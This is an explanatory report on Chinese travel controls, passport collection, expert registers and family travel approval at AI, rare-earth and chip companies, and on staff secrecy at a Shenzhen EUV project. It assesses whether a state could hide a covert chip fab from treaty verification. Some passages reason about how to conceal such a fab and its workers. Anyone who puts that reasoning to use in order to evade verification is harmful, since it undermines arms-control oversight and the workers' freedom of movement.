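# Travel restrictions and surveillance of engineers in sensitive Chinese technology programs

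## What the controls are and why a secret chip plant would need them

China restricts foreign travel by people whose work the state considers sensitive. The restrictions long applied mainly to senior officials and staff who handled state secrets. Since 2025, reporters have also described them at private technology companies, starting with the AI developer DeepSeek. According to these reports, engineers hand in their passports, ask permission before going abroad and work under close surveillance. The reports are relevant to any treaty limiting chip production, because such a treaty would face the question of whether a government could keep workers at a secret chip plant from talking.

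A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, and a covert fab is one that a state hides from other states, for example to evade treaty limits on chip production. Running one takes hundreds or thousands of engineers and technicians, in addition to the people who build and supply it. Any of them could tell a foreign government about it while on holiday abroad, at a conference, after emigrating, or by phone from home. Travel controls make it harder to go abroad or emigrate, but they do little to stop someone from disclosing the fab by phone.

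News reports often conflate five measures that differ considerably in law. The rules for staff with access to secrets are in the *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024, text published by Xinhua) and the State Council's *Regulations on Implementing the Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) surveys the rules on passports and exit bans that apply to everyone.

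| Measure | Who decides | Legal basis | What follows if a person ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | The employer or an official | None needed | No legal penalty |
| Reporting of trips | The employer | Implementing regulations, Art. 52, for staff with access to secrets; employers' own rules for others | Workplace discipline |
| Travel approval | The employer gives an opinion; the body with authority over the person's post or foreign travel decides | State Secrets Law, Art. 45, for staff with access to secrets; Party and government notices for other public employees | Discipline, removal from a secret post, prosecution if the conduct is a crime |
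| Passport collection | The employer or a local authority | Mostly Party and government notices and employers' own rules | Discipline, sometimes a bar on later trips |
| Exit ban | A court, the police or another authority with legal power to impose one | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Art. 12, and many other laws | Border officers stop the person; an illegal crossing can bring prison |

Travellers are legally free to ignore advice, though an engineer may be reluctant to defy a manager who also decides on promotions. A duty to report also lets travellers choose their trips, but it gives the employer a record of where they went and whom they met. Under the other three measures, someone else can stop the trip.

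### The rules for cleared staff

The written rules are strictest for cleared staff (*shemi renyuan*), whose jobs give them access to state secrets. Under Article 43 of the State Secrets Law, employers sort them into core, important and general grades. Nanchang Hangkong University (2018), an aeronautics university, matches these grades to the law's three levels of secret. Core staff handle top-secret matters, whose disclosure would do especially serious harm to national security or interests, and important and general staff handle matters at the two lower levels.

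A chip plant built to evade a treaty would easily fall under these rules. Article 13 requires officials to classify secrets in science and technology, and in economic development, if a leak could harm national security. Private ownership would not exempt the plant. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, reads the secrecy duties as applying to state-owned, private and foreign-invested companies. In *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024), Baker McKenzie expects state secrets to become more relevant to business, especially in high technology.

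Article 21 requires employers to let as few people know a secret as the work allows, so managers might not clear the whole workforce. They might clear the engineers who understood what the plant was for but leave out a technician who maintained its pumps. That technician could still give away the plant's location, and the approval rule for cleared staff would not apply to him.

An employer's personnel department vets candidates before they take up secret posts, and the police and state security organs help if asked (Article 50 of the implementing regulations). Companies that do secret work must staff it with Chinese nationals unless other state rules allow an exception. A fab that had hired engineers with foreign passports would need such an exception.

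The employer's personnel department and secrecy office first give an opinion on a travel request, and whoever has authority over the person's appointment or foreign travel then decides. Article 45 forbids approval if the authorities believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Approved travellers attend secrecy training before they leave and must report promptly on what happens abroad. The law provides for employers to discipline people who break these rules, and secrecy officials who find a serious violation are to recommend moving the person out of the secret post. A breach brings criminal liability only if it amounts to a crime.

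The approval requirement dates from at least 2010, although Ross describes it as new in 2024. NPC Observer's comparison of the State Secrets Law revisions shows the same sentence in Article 37 of the 2010 law. In 2024, legislators added a clause on compensation and an express limit on travel after a person leaves a secret post.

The limit on travel belongs to the cooling-off period (*tuomi qi*), during which a former member of cleared staff may neither take a job nor go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. The duty to keep the secrets themselves continues after the period ends. Neither the law nor the regulations fix its length; Article 53 of the regulations leaves that to the employer. Xie (2021), in *Legal Regulation of the Mobility of Employees with Access to Secrets*, gives ranges that he attributes to the State Secrets Bureau:

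- core staff: two to three years
- important staff: one to two years
- general staff: six months

These figures are second-hand and predate the 2024 revision, so they are a guide to practice rather than to current law. Nanchang Hangkong University keeps managing people at their old grade until the period ends, so a core engineer there remains under travel controls after resigning.

Employers have a motive to choose cooling-off periods at the long end of each range. Xie argues that a company that holds both state secrets and trade secrets can use the period to keep staff away from competitors, and that an employee who disputes its length has no clear way to go to court. He cites an engineer surnamed Zhang at a rocket-engine institute in Xi'an, who left in 2018 for a private company that raised his pay from 120,000 yuan a year to a million. The institute announced that he was classed as important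 cleared staff, with a two-year cooling-off period, and went to labour arbitration to make him come back and serve it on the premises. Xie thinks this misreads the law, which lets people serve the period after they have left. The case also shows that a cleared engineer could leave his job and that the institute sought a remedy only afterwards.

Compensation is the weakest part of the scheme. Xie complained in 2021 that people in the cooling-off period received nothing for the jobs they had to turn down. He contrasted this with ordinary non-compete agreements, under which an employee could claim 30 per cent of average monthly pay even if the contract named no sum. Since 2024 Article 43 has provided for "corresponding treatment or compensation" for cleared staff when secrecy requirements harm their lawful rights, and the regulations require employers to set up a system for it. Neither gives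 an amount, and both refer to other state rules for the details.

### One institute's travel rules

The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping (2019), a state research institute, has published its rules for applying these duties to its staff. Under these rules, the institute generally refuses core cleared staff permission for private trips, such as holidays and family visits. Other cleared staff may normally make one private trip a year, or up to three if they have a medical need or close family posted or studying abroad.

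An applicant fills in a form with the destination, dates, itinerary and reason for the trip. The applicant's department comments first, followed by the secrecy office, the discipline inspectors and the personnel department. The institute leader in charge of secrecy then signs or declines. The personnel department keeps the passport and lends it out for approved trips, and the traveller must return it within ten days of coming back. An applicant who changes destination must apply again.

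On return, travellers must file a statement saying whether anyone abroad tried to recruit them or anything unusual happened, even if the answer is no. The institute threatens to discipline anyone who hides a passport, refuses to hand one in, travels without approval or conceals a trip.

The institute registers its cleared staff and its managers with the police department that issues passports, to stop them from reporting a passport kept in the safe as lost and applying for another. A registered person who wants a new or replacement passport has to go through the same approval and bring the police a letter of consent. Retired staff still in their cooling-off period also need permission, and the secrecy office is consulted first.

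A covert fab would probably be at least as strict as a mapping institute, which is hardly the most secret employer in China. The fab's core engineers could expect to be barred from private foreign travel while they worked there, and perhaps for two or three years afterwards.

### Article 12 and the exit ban

All of this runs through the employer. An exit ban is a formal decision by a competent authority, and border officers enforce it. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in the English version that Song reproduces, gives six grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen:

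1. The person has no valid travel documents, or refuses or evades border inspection.
2. The person is serving a criminal sentence, or is a suspect or defendant in a criminal case.
3. The person is involved in an unsettled civil case and a court has decided against exit.
4. The person is within a no-exit period after a border offence, or after another country sent them back for illegal exit, residence or work.
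5. The person may endanger national security or interests, and competent departments under the State Council, China's cabinet, have decided against exit.
6. Other laws or administrative regulations forbid the exit.

The fifth ground is the one that most obviously applies to an engineer who knows a state secret. Song finds no authoritative definition of "competent departments", "national security or interests" or "endanger", and notes that the authorities have used the clause against dissidents, human rights lawyers and their families, and independent economists. The government could easily use it to keep a fab's engineers in the country.

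The sixth ground lets the State Council add cases by regulation, and the council's Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, ties exit bans to breaches of technology-export rules. Song reports an objection to bans based on such regulations. Under China's Legislation Law, only statutes made by the national legislature can restrict personal liberty, and a ban on leaving the country is arguably such a restriction.

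People often learn of a ban only at the airport. A 1987 notice calls for early notification, but Song writes that officials usually just enter the name in the border-control database. Courts tend to start with three months and renew, while the police normally set one year, with an exceptional maximum of five. Travellers can challenge a ban in theory, but this is difficult when nobody will tell them which authority imposed it. Anyone who secretly crosses the border risks up to a year in prison under Article 322 of the Criminal Law if the circumstances are serious, which includes acting with an overseas organisation or harming the national interest while abroad.

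China's exit-ban system could handle the number of people who work at a chip plant. Chinese courts barred 34,000 debtors from leaving the country in the three years before March 2019, far more people than work in any one fab. But a list of banned engineers would itself be sensitive, because a spy with access to the border database could use it to identify the plant's workers.

Collecting passports avoids that list of formal bans but has much the same effect. The first ground of Article 12 bars a person without a passport from leaving the country, and no central department has to make a decision.

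### How far passport collection already reaches

The legal basis for collecting passports is uneven. The State Secrets Law and its implementing regulations require approval for travel but do not mention keeping passports. The Passport Law, as Song explains, lets courts, prosecutors, police, state security organs and supervisory authorities seize the passport of a party to a pending case when the case requires it, but it does not list employers. A national rule does exist for graduate students with access to secrets. The *Measures for Graduate Students and Theses Involving State Secrets* (2016), which China's degree committee, Education Ministry and State Secrets Bureau issued together, instruct universities to hold these students' passports. The students must return them within a week of a trip and report in writing on how they followed the secrecy rules.

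For most other public employees, the practice rests on notices from the Communist Party and the police. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics (2018) cites two of them, a provincial notice from 2003 and a central one from 2015, in rules that apply well beyond staff who do secret work. The university holds the passports of its middle managers, people in government talent programmes and everyone ranked associate professor or above. Staff who refuse face Party or administrative discipline. Some employees of state companies, like some public servants, must attach a statement of opinion from their employer to a passport application, and Song describes the employer's consent as essential in practice.

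Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that "safekeeping" of passports, long common for senior officials, has spread to lower-level employees, including those at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities say they want to prevent graft and leaks. The best-known cases are the schoolteachers whom the Financial Times interviewed in October 2024. Firstpost's *Why China is asking school teachers to hand in their passports* (2024), which draws on the Financial Times and Reuters, quotes a primary school teacher in Sichuan who said all teachers and public sector employees in her city had to hand in their passports. Teachers in Anhui and Hubei gave similar accounts.

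Written rules in one district of the city of Wenzhou generally limited teachers to one trip abroad a year, of less than 20 days. Teachers who did not hand in their passports or who travelled without permission faced anything from "criticism and education" to referral to the anti-corruption authority, and a travel ban of two to five years.

Some of the people in the Firstpost article had no apparent connection to secrets. An entry-level salesperson at a state-owned bank in Nanjing handed in her passport when she was hired, and after resigning she waited six months for a "de-secrecy process" before she got it back. Her wait was the cooling-off period Xie gives for general cleared staff. A 76-year-old who had retired from a state aircraft maker over ten years earlier told Reuters that his former employer took his passport in 2024 and barred him from visiting family abroad.

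Chinese authorities have also collected passports from whole populations. In 2015 police in Ili, a prefecture in the Xinjiang region, ordered every resident with an ordinary passport to surrender it or have it invalidated. Human Rights Watch says the authorities confiscated all previously issued passports across Xinjiang the following year.

Collecting passports at a single factory would be easy by comparison. Managers could take them from cleaners and drivers as well as lithography engineers, without having to decide who knew a secret. This would cover the technician whom the clearance rules leave out. Where schoolteachers and bank clerks also hand in their passports, the collection would draw little notice and reveal little about what the plant makes.

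### The evidence

Universities and research institutes often post their travel rules online, so the rules are known in detail, but they do not show how strictly a personnel office applies them. Evidence about technology companies comes mostly from unnamed employees and other insiders who spoke to reporters, with little or no official confirmation. The schoolteachers also spoke anonymously, and the foreign ministry told the Financial Times that it was not aware of the situation.

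## Passports and travel approval at AI, chip and rare-earth companies

Most of what is publicly known about travel controls at Chinese AI and rare-earth companies comes from five news reports published between February 2025 and September 2026: two by The Wall Street Journal, two by Bloomberg and one by The Information, a technology news site. All five rely on unnamed sources, and no Chinese agency or company appears to have publicly confirmed any of them. Other outlets repeated the reports in many languages, so a claim that appears in many places usually goes back to a single report. These outlets sometimes overstated the original, presenting advice as a ban or a company's rule as the government's.

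### Advice to AI founders and researchers

The Journal published the first report on 28 February 2025. According to the summary in Taipei Times (2025), Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. They also discouraged executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting American allies unless the trip was essential. Executives who went anyway were to report their plans to the authorities before leaving and, after returning, report what they had done and whom they had met.

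By the categories used for public employees and cleared staff, this was advice combined with a duty to report, and the executives could still decide to go. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* describes clear instructions from authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang province, but no formal ban. Zhejiang is home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that also develops AI models.

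Officials reportedly feared that travellers would disclose confidential details of China's progress, that American companies would acquire Chinese technology through takeovers or licences, and that skilled people would emigrate. They also feared arrests like that of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the electronics company Huawei, whom Canada detained in 2018 at Washington's request. Officials thought the United States might use an AI executive as a bargaining chip in the same way. If an engineer from a covert fab were arrested abroad, a foreign government could question the engineer or offer to drop the charges in return for information about the plant.

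The Journal reported that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and that the founder of another major AI start-up cancelled a visit to the United States in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* presents both decisions as results of the official advice, but the Taipei Times summary attributes only the cancelled visit to instructions from Beijing. Liang may have had other reasons for declining. The cancelled visit is more informative because it shows officials intervening in a private founder's travel before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025.

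Neither the White House nor the State Council Information Office, which handles the Chinese government's press relations, immediately responded to requests for comment. On 17 March, Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) described the advice as an order prohibiting AI experts from visiting the United States.

### Passports at DeepSeek

That Firstpost article was about a stricter measure, which Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu had reported in The Information that month. In January 2025, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through problems in steps, and presented it as a match for leading American models at a much lower cost. Three people familiar with the company said its executives had since barred some of its model developers from traveling abroad freely. According to Firstpost, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some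 employees' passports to enforce the restriction.

Kylie Robison, a reporter at The Verge cited by Firstpost, wrote that DeepSeek restricted travel to keep its staff from revealing sensitive material, some of which might count as a trade secret or a state secret. If the engineers handled state secrets, DeepSeek should have classed them as cleared staff, and the State Secrets Law would have required approval for their trips. That law gave no one authority over their personal travel if they knew only trade secrets.

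It is also unclear who wanted the passports collected. The Information's sources attributed the restrictions to company executives, while The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it is unconfirmed whether management or the authorities initiated them. Both may have been involved, since officials can ask a company to restrict travel and leave it to issue the rule. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to keep its researchers away from foreign employers. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, then says that High-Flyer did. Reports also differed on the government's role in calling DeepSeek a "national treasure". Osawa and Liu wrote that the company had earned a status akin to one, which Firstpost turned into a label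 applied by Xi Jinping's administration.

The government's role is clearer in a second measure. Two other people told The Information that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Such meetings can reveal a lot even if no employee leaves the country, because investors usually ask how a company makes its product and what it costs. Firstpost adds that Liang was already reluctant to accept new owners who might influence how he ran the business.

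The authorities were also said to be warning headhunters not to poach DeepSeek's staff, according to Noqta, a Tunisian website summarising Bloomberg's 2026 reporting. The evidence is thin, but such warnings would make sense alongside the passport rule, because an engineer without a passport can still join a rival in Beijing, and such moves often begin with a call from a recruiter.

Nobody has reported how many people handed in their passports. The Decoder put DeepSeek's workforce at about 130 and High-Flyer's at about 200. Even collecting passports from every DeepSeek employee would have been a small task compared with doing so at a fab with hundreds or thousands of workers. The restrictions were first reported at most about two months after R1's release, so a private company with no published travel rules could evidently impose them within weeks.

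News of the restrictions spread just as fast. Three people familiar with a company of about 130 employees described its new travel rules to a foreign news site. They may have been investors or business partners rather than staff, and discussing a travel rule is far less dangerous than revealing a technical secret. Still, keeping passports in High-Flyer's safe did not prevent the story from reaching the foreign press. The operators of a covert fab would have to worry about a similar leak, because a report that an unremarkable factory had suddenly started collecting passports could lead foreign analysts to examine it more closely.

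#### When the DeepSeek measures began

The DeepSeek restrictions date from early 2025, though some later accounts place them in 2026. R1 came out in January 2025, and Firstpost explained the passport collection on 17 March 2025. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, is a year off when it says the controls began at DeepSeek "earlier this year" and that the first public case came in March, shortly after R1.

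The confusion probably arises because DeepSeek's staff came under two sets of controls. From early 2025, the company restricted travel and High-Flyer held passports. The requirement for approval from government agencies, which Bloomberg reported in May 2026, dates from early 2026.

### The register of rare-earth specialists

Between those two dates, the Commerce Ministry began compiling information on experts across the rare-earth industry. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China mines about 60 per cent of the world's supply and refines almost 90 per cent, according to Deutsche Welle figures cited in Newser's *China Tightens Grip on Its Rare-Earth Secrets* (2025). In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of seven of the metals. Export restrictions work as leverage only while other countries cannot easily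 produce the materials themselves, and experienced Chinese engineers could help them learn how.

On 25 June 2025 Jon Emont reported in the Wall Street Journal that the ministry had asked rare-earth companies in China in recent weeks for lists of their technical specialists. The lists had to include each specialist's expertise, education, research background and personal information, according to TipRanks' summary, *China asks rare-earth companies for information on experts, WSJ reports*. People familiar with the requests said the ministry wanted a formal catalogue of Chinese nationals with rare-earth expertise so that officials could keep track of them and make sure they did not go abroad and reveal secrets.

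TrendForce's *China’s New Rare Earth Rules Reportedly Target Experts, Curb Overseas Travel* reports that the lists included staff who process raw rare earths and staff who turn them into magnets for cars, wind turbines, drones and fighter jets.

The evidence for passport collection is weaker than the evidence for the lists. Only one of the Journal's sources said some experts had been told to hand their passports to their companies or to local authorities. TrendForce nevertheless writes that China is requiring firms to register technical staff and collect their passports, as if both applied to the whole industry. The Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information* reports that only some experts received the instruction, but does not mention that the claim came from a single source.

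#### How a register helps officials monitor people

The Journal's sources described the register's purpose but said less about how officials would use it. The contents of the lists and the way Chinese exit controls work indicate its likely uses.

Personal information lets officials match a name on a company's staff list to government records. With an identity number, the police can check whether a person holds a passport, and border officers can check when that person last left the country. The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping already does something similar by registering its cleared staff with the police department that issues passports. With an industry-wide register, officials could do the same for people at companies that had never classed anyone as cleared.

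The entries on expertise help officials decide whom to watch. A chemist who knows how to separate two nearly identical metals could save a foreign competitor years of work, far more than a colleague who schedules deliveries. Education and research background can point to contacts abroad, such as a former university supervisor or a co-author. A trip to see one of them might attract more questions than a holiday.

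A register also helps officials follow people who change jobs. An employer that collects passports generally can no longer control people's travel once they resign, except for cleared staff in their cooling-off period. If companies send in updated lists, officials can compare them, see whose names have been dropped and ask where those people went. A former employer would seldom know, and might have no reason to tell the ministry if it did.

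The ministry that holds the names also oversees China's export controls, as Trivium China's *MofCom's making a REE expert list, and checking it twice* (2025) points out. An engineer who advises a foreign magnet factory may be exporting controlled technology without shipping anything, and under Order No. 841 a breach of technology-export rules can now lead to an exit ban. According to TrendForce, which cites Reuters, the government also introduced a national tracking system in late May 2025 that requires magnet producers to report their trade volumes and customers' names online. Officials could in principle compare the two sets of records and notice that a specialist was planning to visit a country where a producer had a new customer.

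The register relies on companies to submit names, and a manager who wants an engineer free to visit foreign customers may leave him off. It also misses people who retired or changed industry before companies submitted their first lists, unless the ministry asks about former staff too.

A government hiding a fab could draw up a similar register for the chip industry. The register would also cover ordinary companies, so a foreign spy who obtained it would find the covert fab's engineers listed among thousands of others. But each entry would need a plausible employer, and someone comparing old and new versions might notice that a group of lithography specialists had all left their companies within a few months. The register would therefore be safest if the engineers officially remained employees of their old companies while working at the covert fab.

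### Travel approval for selected AI staff

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that the government had begun to directly restrict travel by AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), people doing advanced AI work whom agencies considered strategically important now needed approval from the authorities before going abroad. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive.

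Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, lists start-up founders, researchers and executives among those affected. He notes that China had restricted travel by academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies for years, but that the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private business were new. He adds that the criteria were unclear, including whether seniority or role counted for more.

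If the agencies did select individuals by their importance to the country, their method differed from the system for cleared staff, which selects people by the post they hold. An agency that selects individuals can include a junior researcher who solved a difficult training problem and leave out a vice-president who knows only the budget. It could also include an engineer at a supplier, over whom the main company has no authority.

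The method suits an AI developer better than a fab, because a few researchers at an AI company may know most of what a competitor would want. The most damaging fact about a covert fab might be that it exists, and a list of strategically important people would probably leave out most of those who know that.

Accounts of the May report also differ on what people had to do. Bloomberg described a requirement to get approval. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, wrote that companies were asking leading engineers and researchers to surrender their passports because their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. It added that companies sometimes presented this as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. The Next Web's account may be accurate for some companies, but it conflates travel approval with passport surrender, and the two work differently at the border.

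An engineer whose passport has been collected cannot get through the border check. One who still has his passport but lacks travel approval can go to the airport, and border officers would have grounds to stop him only if an authority had also entered a formal exit ban against him. Without a ban, the approval rule depends on his fear of what would happen to his career, his company or himself when he came back. That fear may be enough to deter a founder with a business to run in China, but it is much less effective against someone who has decided not to return, which would be the main concern for those running a covert fab.

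The number of people affected is unknown. The Next Web says it has grown from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers, but gives no source for the larger figure, which looks like an estimate of how far the controls might spread. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese AI developer, had not commented publicly by the evening of the report.

### Approval for spouses and children

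Bloomberg's second report, on 28 September 2026, extended its coverage of these controls to executives' families and the chip industry. Internetua's *China restricts foreign travel by AI specialists and their families* (2026) quotes it at length in Ukrainian. Spouses, children and other immediate relatives of certain AI and chip executives had to get Beijing's permission before leaving the country, even for a short trip, if the authorities regarded the executive's work as critical to national security. Two sources said that agencies had already told several people that their relatives' trips needed approval, and Bloomberg's sources expected the list to grow.

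This was not a general ban on travel by technology workers' families. Huang (2026), in *Afraid They Will All Go to the United States?*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, cites Bloomberg as reporting that the measures did not stop everyone concerned from leaving and that it was unclear whether the same rule applied to all restricted staff. Some retellings omitted these caveats. Do (2026), in *To This Extent to Stop Technology Leaks?*, an article in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, begins by saying that China had decided to extend the restrictions on top AI experts to their families, which sounds as if the rule applied to all such families.

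Wu (2026), in *Ever Wider Control*, also for Newtalk, writes that China's existing restrictions on key university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies already sometimes extended to their families. According to Wu, officials want to prevent technology from leaking through close relatives, while outside observers suspect the main aim is to stop whole families from fleeing.

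The second explanation fits how such a rule would work. A spouse may know little about chip production, but an executive travelling alone has a strong reason to return if his wife and children are still in China. Before the extension, his family could have left for what looked like a holiday, and he could have joined them on an approved business trip and stayed abroad. If officials have to approve each person's trip, they can prevent the whole family from being abroad at the same time. They can also refuse a child who wants to study in the country where the parent has a conference.

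A company can discipline an executive who refuses to hand in a passport, but it cannot discipline relatives who work elsewhere. This makes it more likely that government agencies were behind the family rule, as Bloomberg's sources said, rather than companies acting on their own.

Its legal basis is uncertain. The travel provisions of the State Secrets Law apply to cleared staff and do not mention their relatives. Wu treats Order No. 841, which had come into force two weeks earlier, as the legal source for wider controls. But the provision Huang describes covers people who break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security, and a child who goes to Thailand for a week has not broken those rules. Officials could perhaps rely on the older clause in Article 12 about people who may endanger national security, or simply tell the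 executive what they expect.

Some coverage linked the family rule to Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. The authorities had barred its founders from leaving China, and officials had grown more worried about losing technology and talent after the American company Meta bought Manus. But Huang reports no evidence that the case directly prompted the controls on families.

### Chipmakers and toolmakers

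The September report is the main evidence that travel approval rules now apply to private chip companies, but it is not very specific. Jeong (2026), in *China Tightens Control of Core AI and Chip Talent*, summarises it for the Korean news site iNews24 as covering some AI and chip executives whose work is closely tied to national security. None of the summaries names a chip company or mentions process engineers, who run the production steps in a fab and would know the most about how a covert fab worked.

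There appear to be no reports of passport collection or travel approval at the companies a Chinese chip programme would most obviously draw on, including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker; the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT; and Naura, which builds chip-making equipment. There also appear to be no reports of a further extension since September.

This lack of coverage is weak evidence that the companies leave their engineers free to travel. All four have substantial state investors, and employees of state companies have long needed their employers' consent to get a passport or go abroad. Reporters would have less reason to treat such a rule as news at SMIC than at a hedge fund's AI subsidiary. The companies may also have tight controls and staff who do not talk about them. A researcher looking for a covert fab could not use press coverage alone to determine which explanation is correct.

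### The reported cases

| Case and original report | People covered | What they had to do | Who imposed it | Unnamed sources | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI travel advice, February 2025 (Wall Street Journal) | AI founders and researchers; executives in AI and robotics | Avoid the United States and its allies; report plans and contacts | Authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang | Several, number not given | State Council Information Office did not immediately respond |
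| DeepSeek, March 2025 (The Information) | Some staff developing AI models | Stop travelling freely; some handed in passports | Company executives; High-Flyer held the passports | Three on travel, two others on investors | Whether officials gave the order; how many staff |
| Rare-earth register, June 2025 (Wall Street Journal) | Specialists in processing and magnets | Appear on a list for the ministry; some handed in passports | Commerce Ministry for the lists; unclear for the passports | Several on the lists, one on passports | How many people; how officials use the lists |
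| AI travel approval, May 2026 (Bloomberg) | Selected founders, researchers and executives at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies | Get approval before going abroad | Government agencies | Several, number not given | Selection criteria; DeepSeek had not commented |
| Family travel approval, September 2026 (Bloomberg) | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Get approval even for short trips | Government agencies | Several; two said agencies had already notified people | Which chip companies; whether all restricted staff's families |

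## The secret lithography project in Shenzhen

Much less is known about how China controls people inside a secret chip site than about the reported rules on foreign travel for staff at AI and chip companies. The closest known case is a laboratory in Shenzhen, in southern China, where engineers are trying to copy the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nearly everything public about its staff comes from Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), an investigation by Fanny Potkin that relies mostly on unnamed sources. The laboratory develops equipment and has not made working chips, so it is not a fab. But its managers had to keep both the work and the workers secret, as the managers of a covert fab would.

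### What the prototype can do

EUV lithography prints very fine circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. In ASML's machines, lasers hit droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct the light onto a mask carrying the circuit pattern and then onto a silicon wafer. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, so they must expose the same layer several times to print the finest patterns. The mirrors in EUV machines are especially hard to copy. According to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if one were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car.

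Two people with knowledge of the Shenzhen project told Reuters that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. It filled almost an entire factory floor, whereas an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip, largely because the team could not obtain optics as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

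There appear to be no reports of working chips since then. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described an EUV prototype that had produced no chips. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source, compared with almost 600 watts for ASML's. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The same month, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development, but *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026) reports no timetable.

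Most outside forecasts are later than the project's own targets. Analysts at the bank UBS compared patents and concluded that China was roughly where ASML had been in 2004 and was unlikely to have a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses the late 2030s as its starting point for commercial-scale production. It gives little weight to a machine that can produce light or a few chips under controlled conditions, because commercial production is far more demanding. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with its EUV machines until about 2019.

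A covert fab built in the next few years would therefore probably use DUV machines. China has started to make its own, according to a single anonymous source cited in Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026).

### Doubts about the story

Van Gerven (2025), an editor at the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, writes in *China’s EUV “breakthrough”?* that "prototype" is too generous a word for the Shenzhen machine. He says hundreds of laboratories could generate EUV light if they tried. Reuters gave no figure for the light's power and few details about the optics, and it did not mention the stages that move the wafer or the equipment that measures and corrects the printing.

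Tom's Hardware Italia (2025) noted that it is also unclear how engineers could take apart a machine that nobody had delivered to China. Reuters' sources offered a partial answer, saying the project salvaged parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers and relied on what former ASML staff remembered. They also said the team was working on components from both EUV and DUV machines. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that ASML denies ever shipping an EUV-specific part to China. Both accounts could be true if a supplier or another third party sold the parts, which some experts quoted in The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* consider possible.

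Chinese officials and companies also have reasons to exaggerate. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the Reuters investigation, explains that local governments, universities and firms advertise small advances to win attention and money from Beijing. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist in EUV technology, says that China might be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States to lift export restrictions. An official with that aim could have arranged the leak to Reuters.

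That seems unlikely, because much of what the sources said was unflattering. They described a crude machine that depended on foreign parts and knowledge brought from ASML. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, accused Reuters of being anxious about China's progress, but Asia Times notes that the Global Times did not deny that the laboratory existed.

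Most of these doubts are about the machine, so the account of how managers controlled the staff may be accurate even if the machine never prints a chip.

### The controls on staff

#### False names

A person familiar with the recruitment of one veteran Chinese engineer from ASML told Reuters that he received a generous signing bonus and an identification card in a false name. Inside the compound, the person said, the engineer recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and was instructed to call them by their false names. A second person independently confirmed that recruits received false identification to hide their identities from other workers, so the use of aliases is among the better-supported claims in the investigation.

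Because the engineers use aliases, a technician who tells a friend about the new boss cannot give the boss's real name, and someone who steals a staff list cannot use it to find the engineers' patents or previous jobs. Scientists in China's nuclear weapons programme also used aliases.

But the aliases did not hide recruits from people who already knew them. EUV lithography is a small field, so the recruits with the most valuable experience were likely to meet someone from their old company. Any engineer who recognised a former colleague could give that person's real name to a foreign government.

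Reuters does not specify whether the cards were workplace badges or state identity cards. A badge would hide an engineer's name only within the compound. A state identity card in a false name could also keep the real name off train tickets, phone contracts and leases, which a foreign intelligence service might otherwise use to trace the engineer to Shenzhen.

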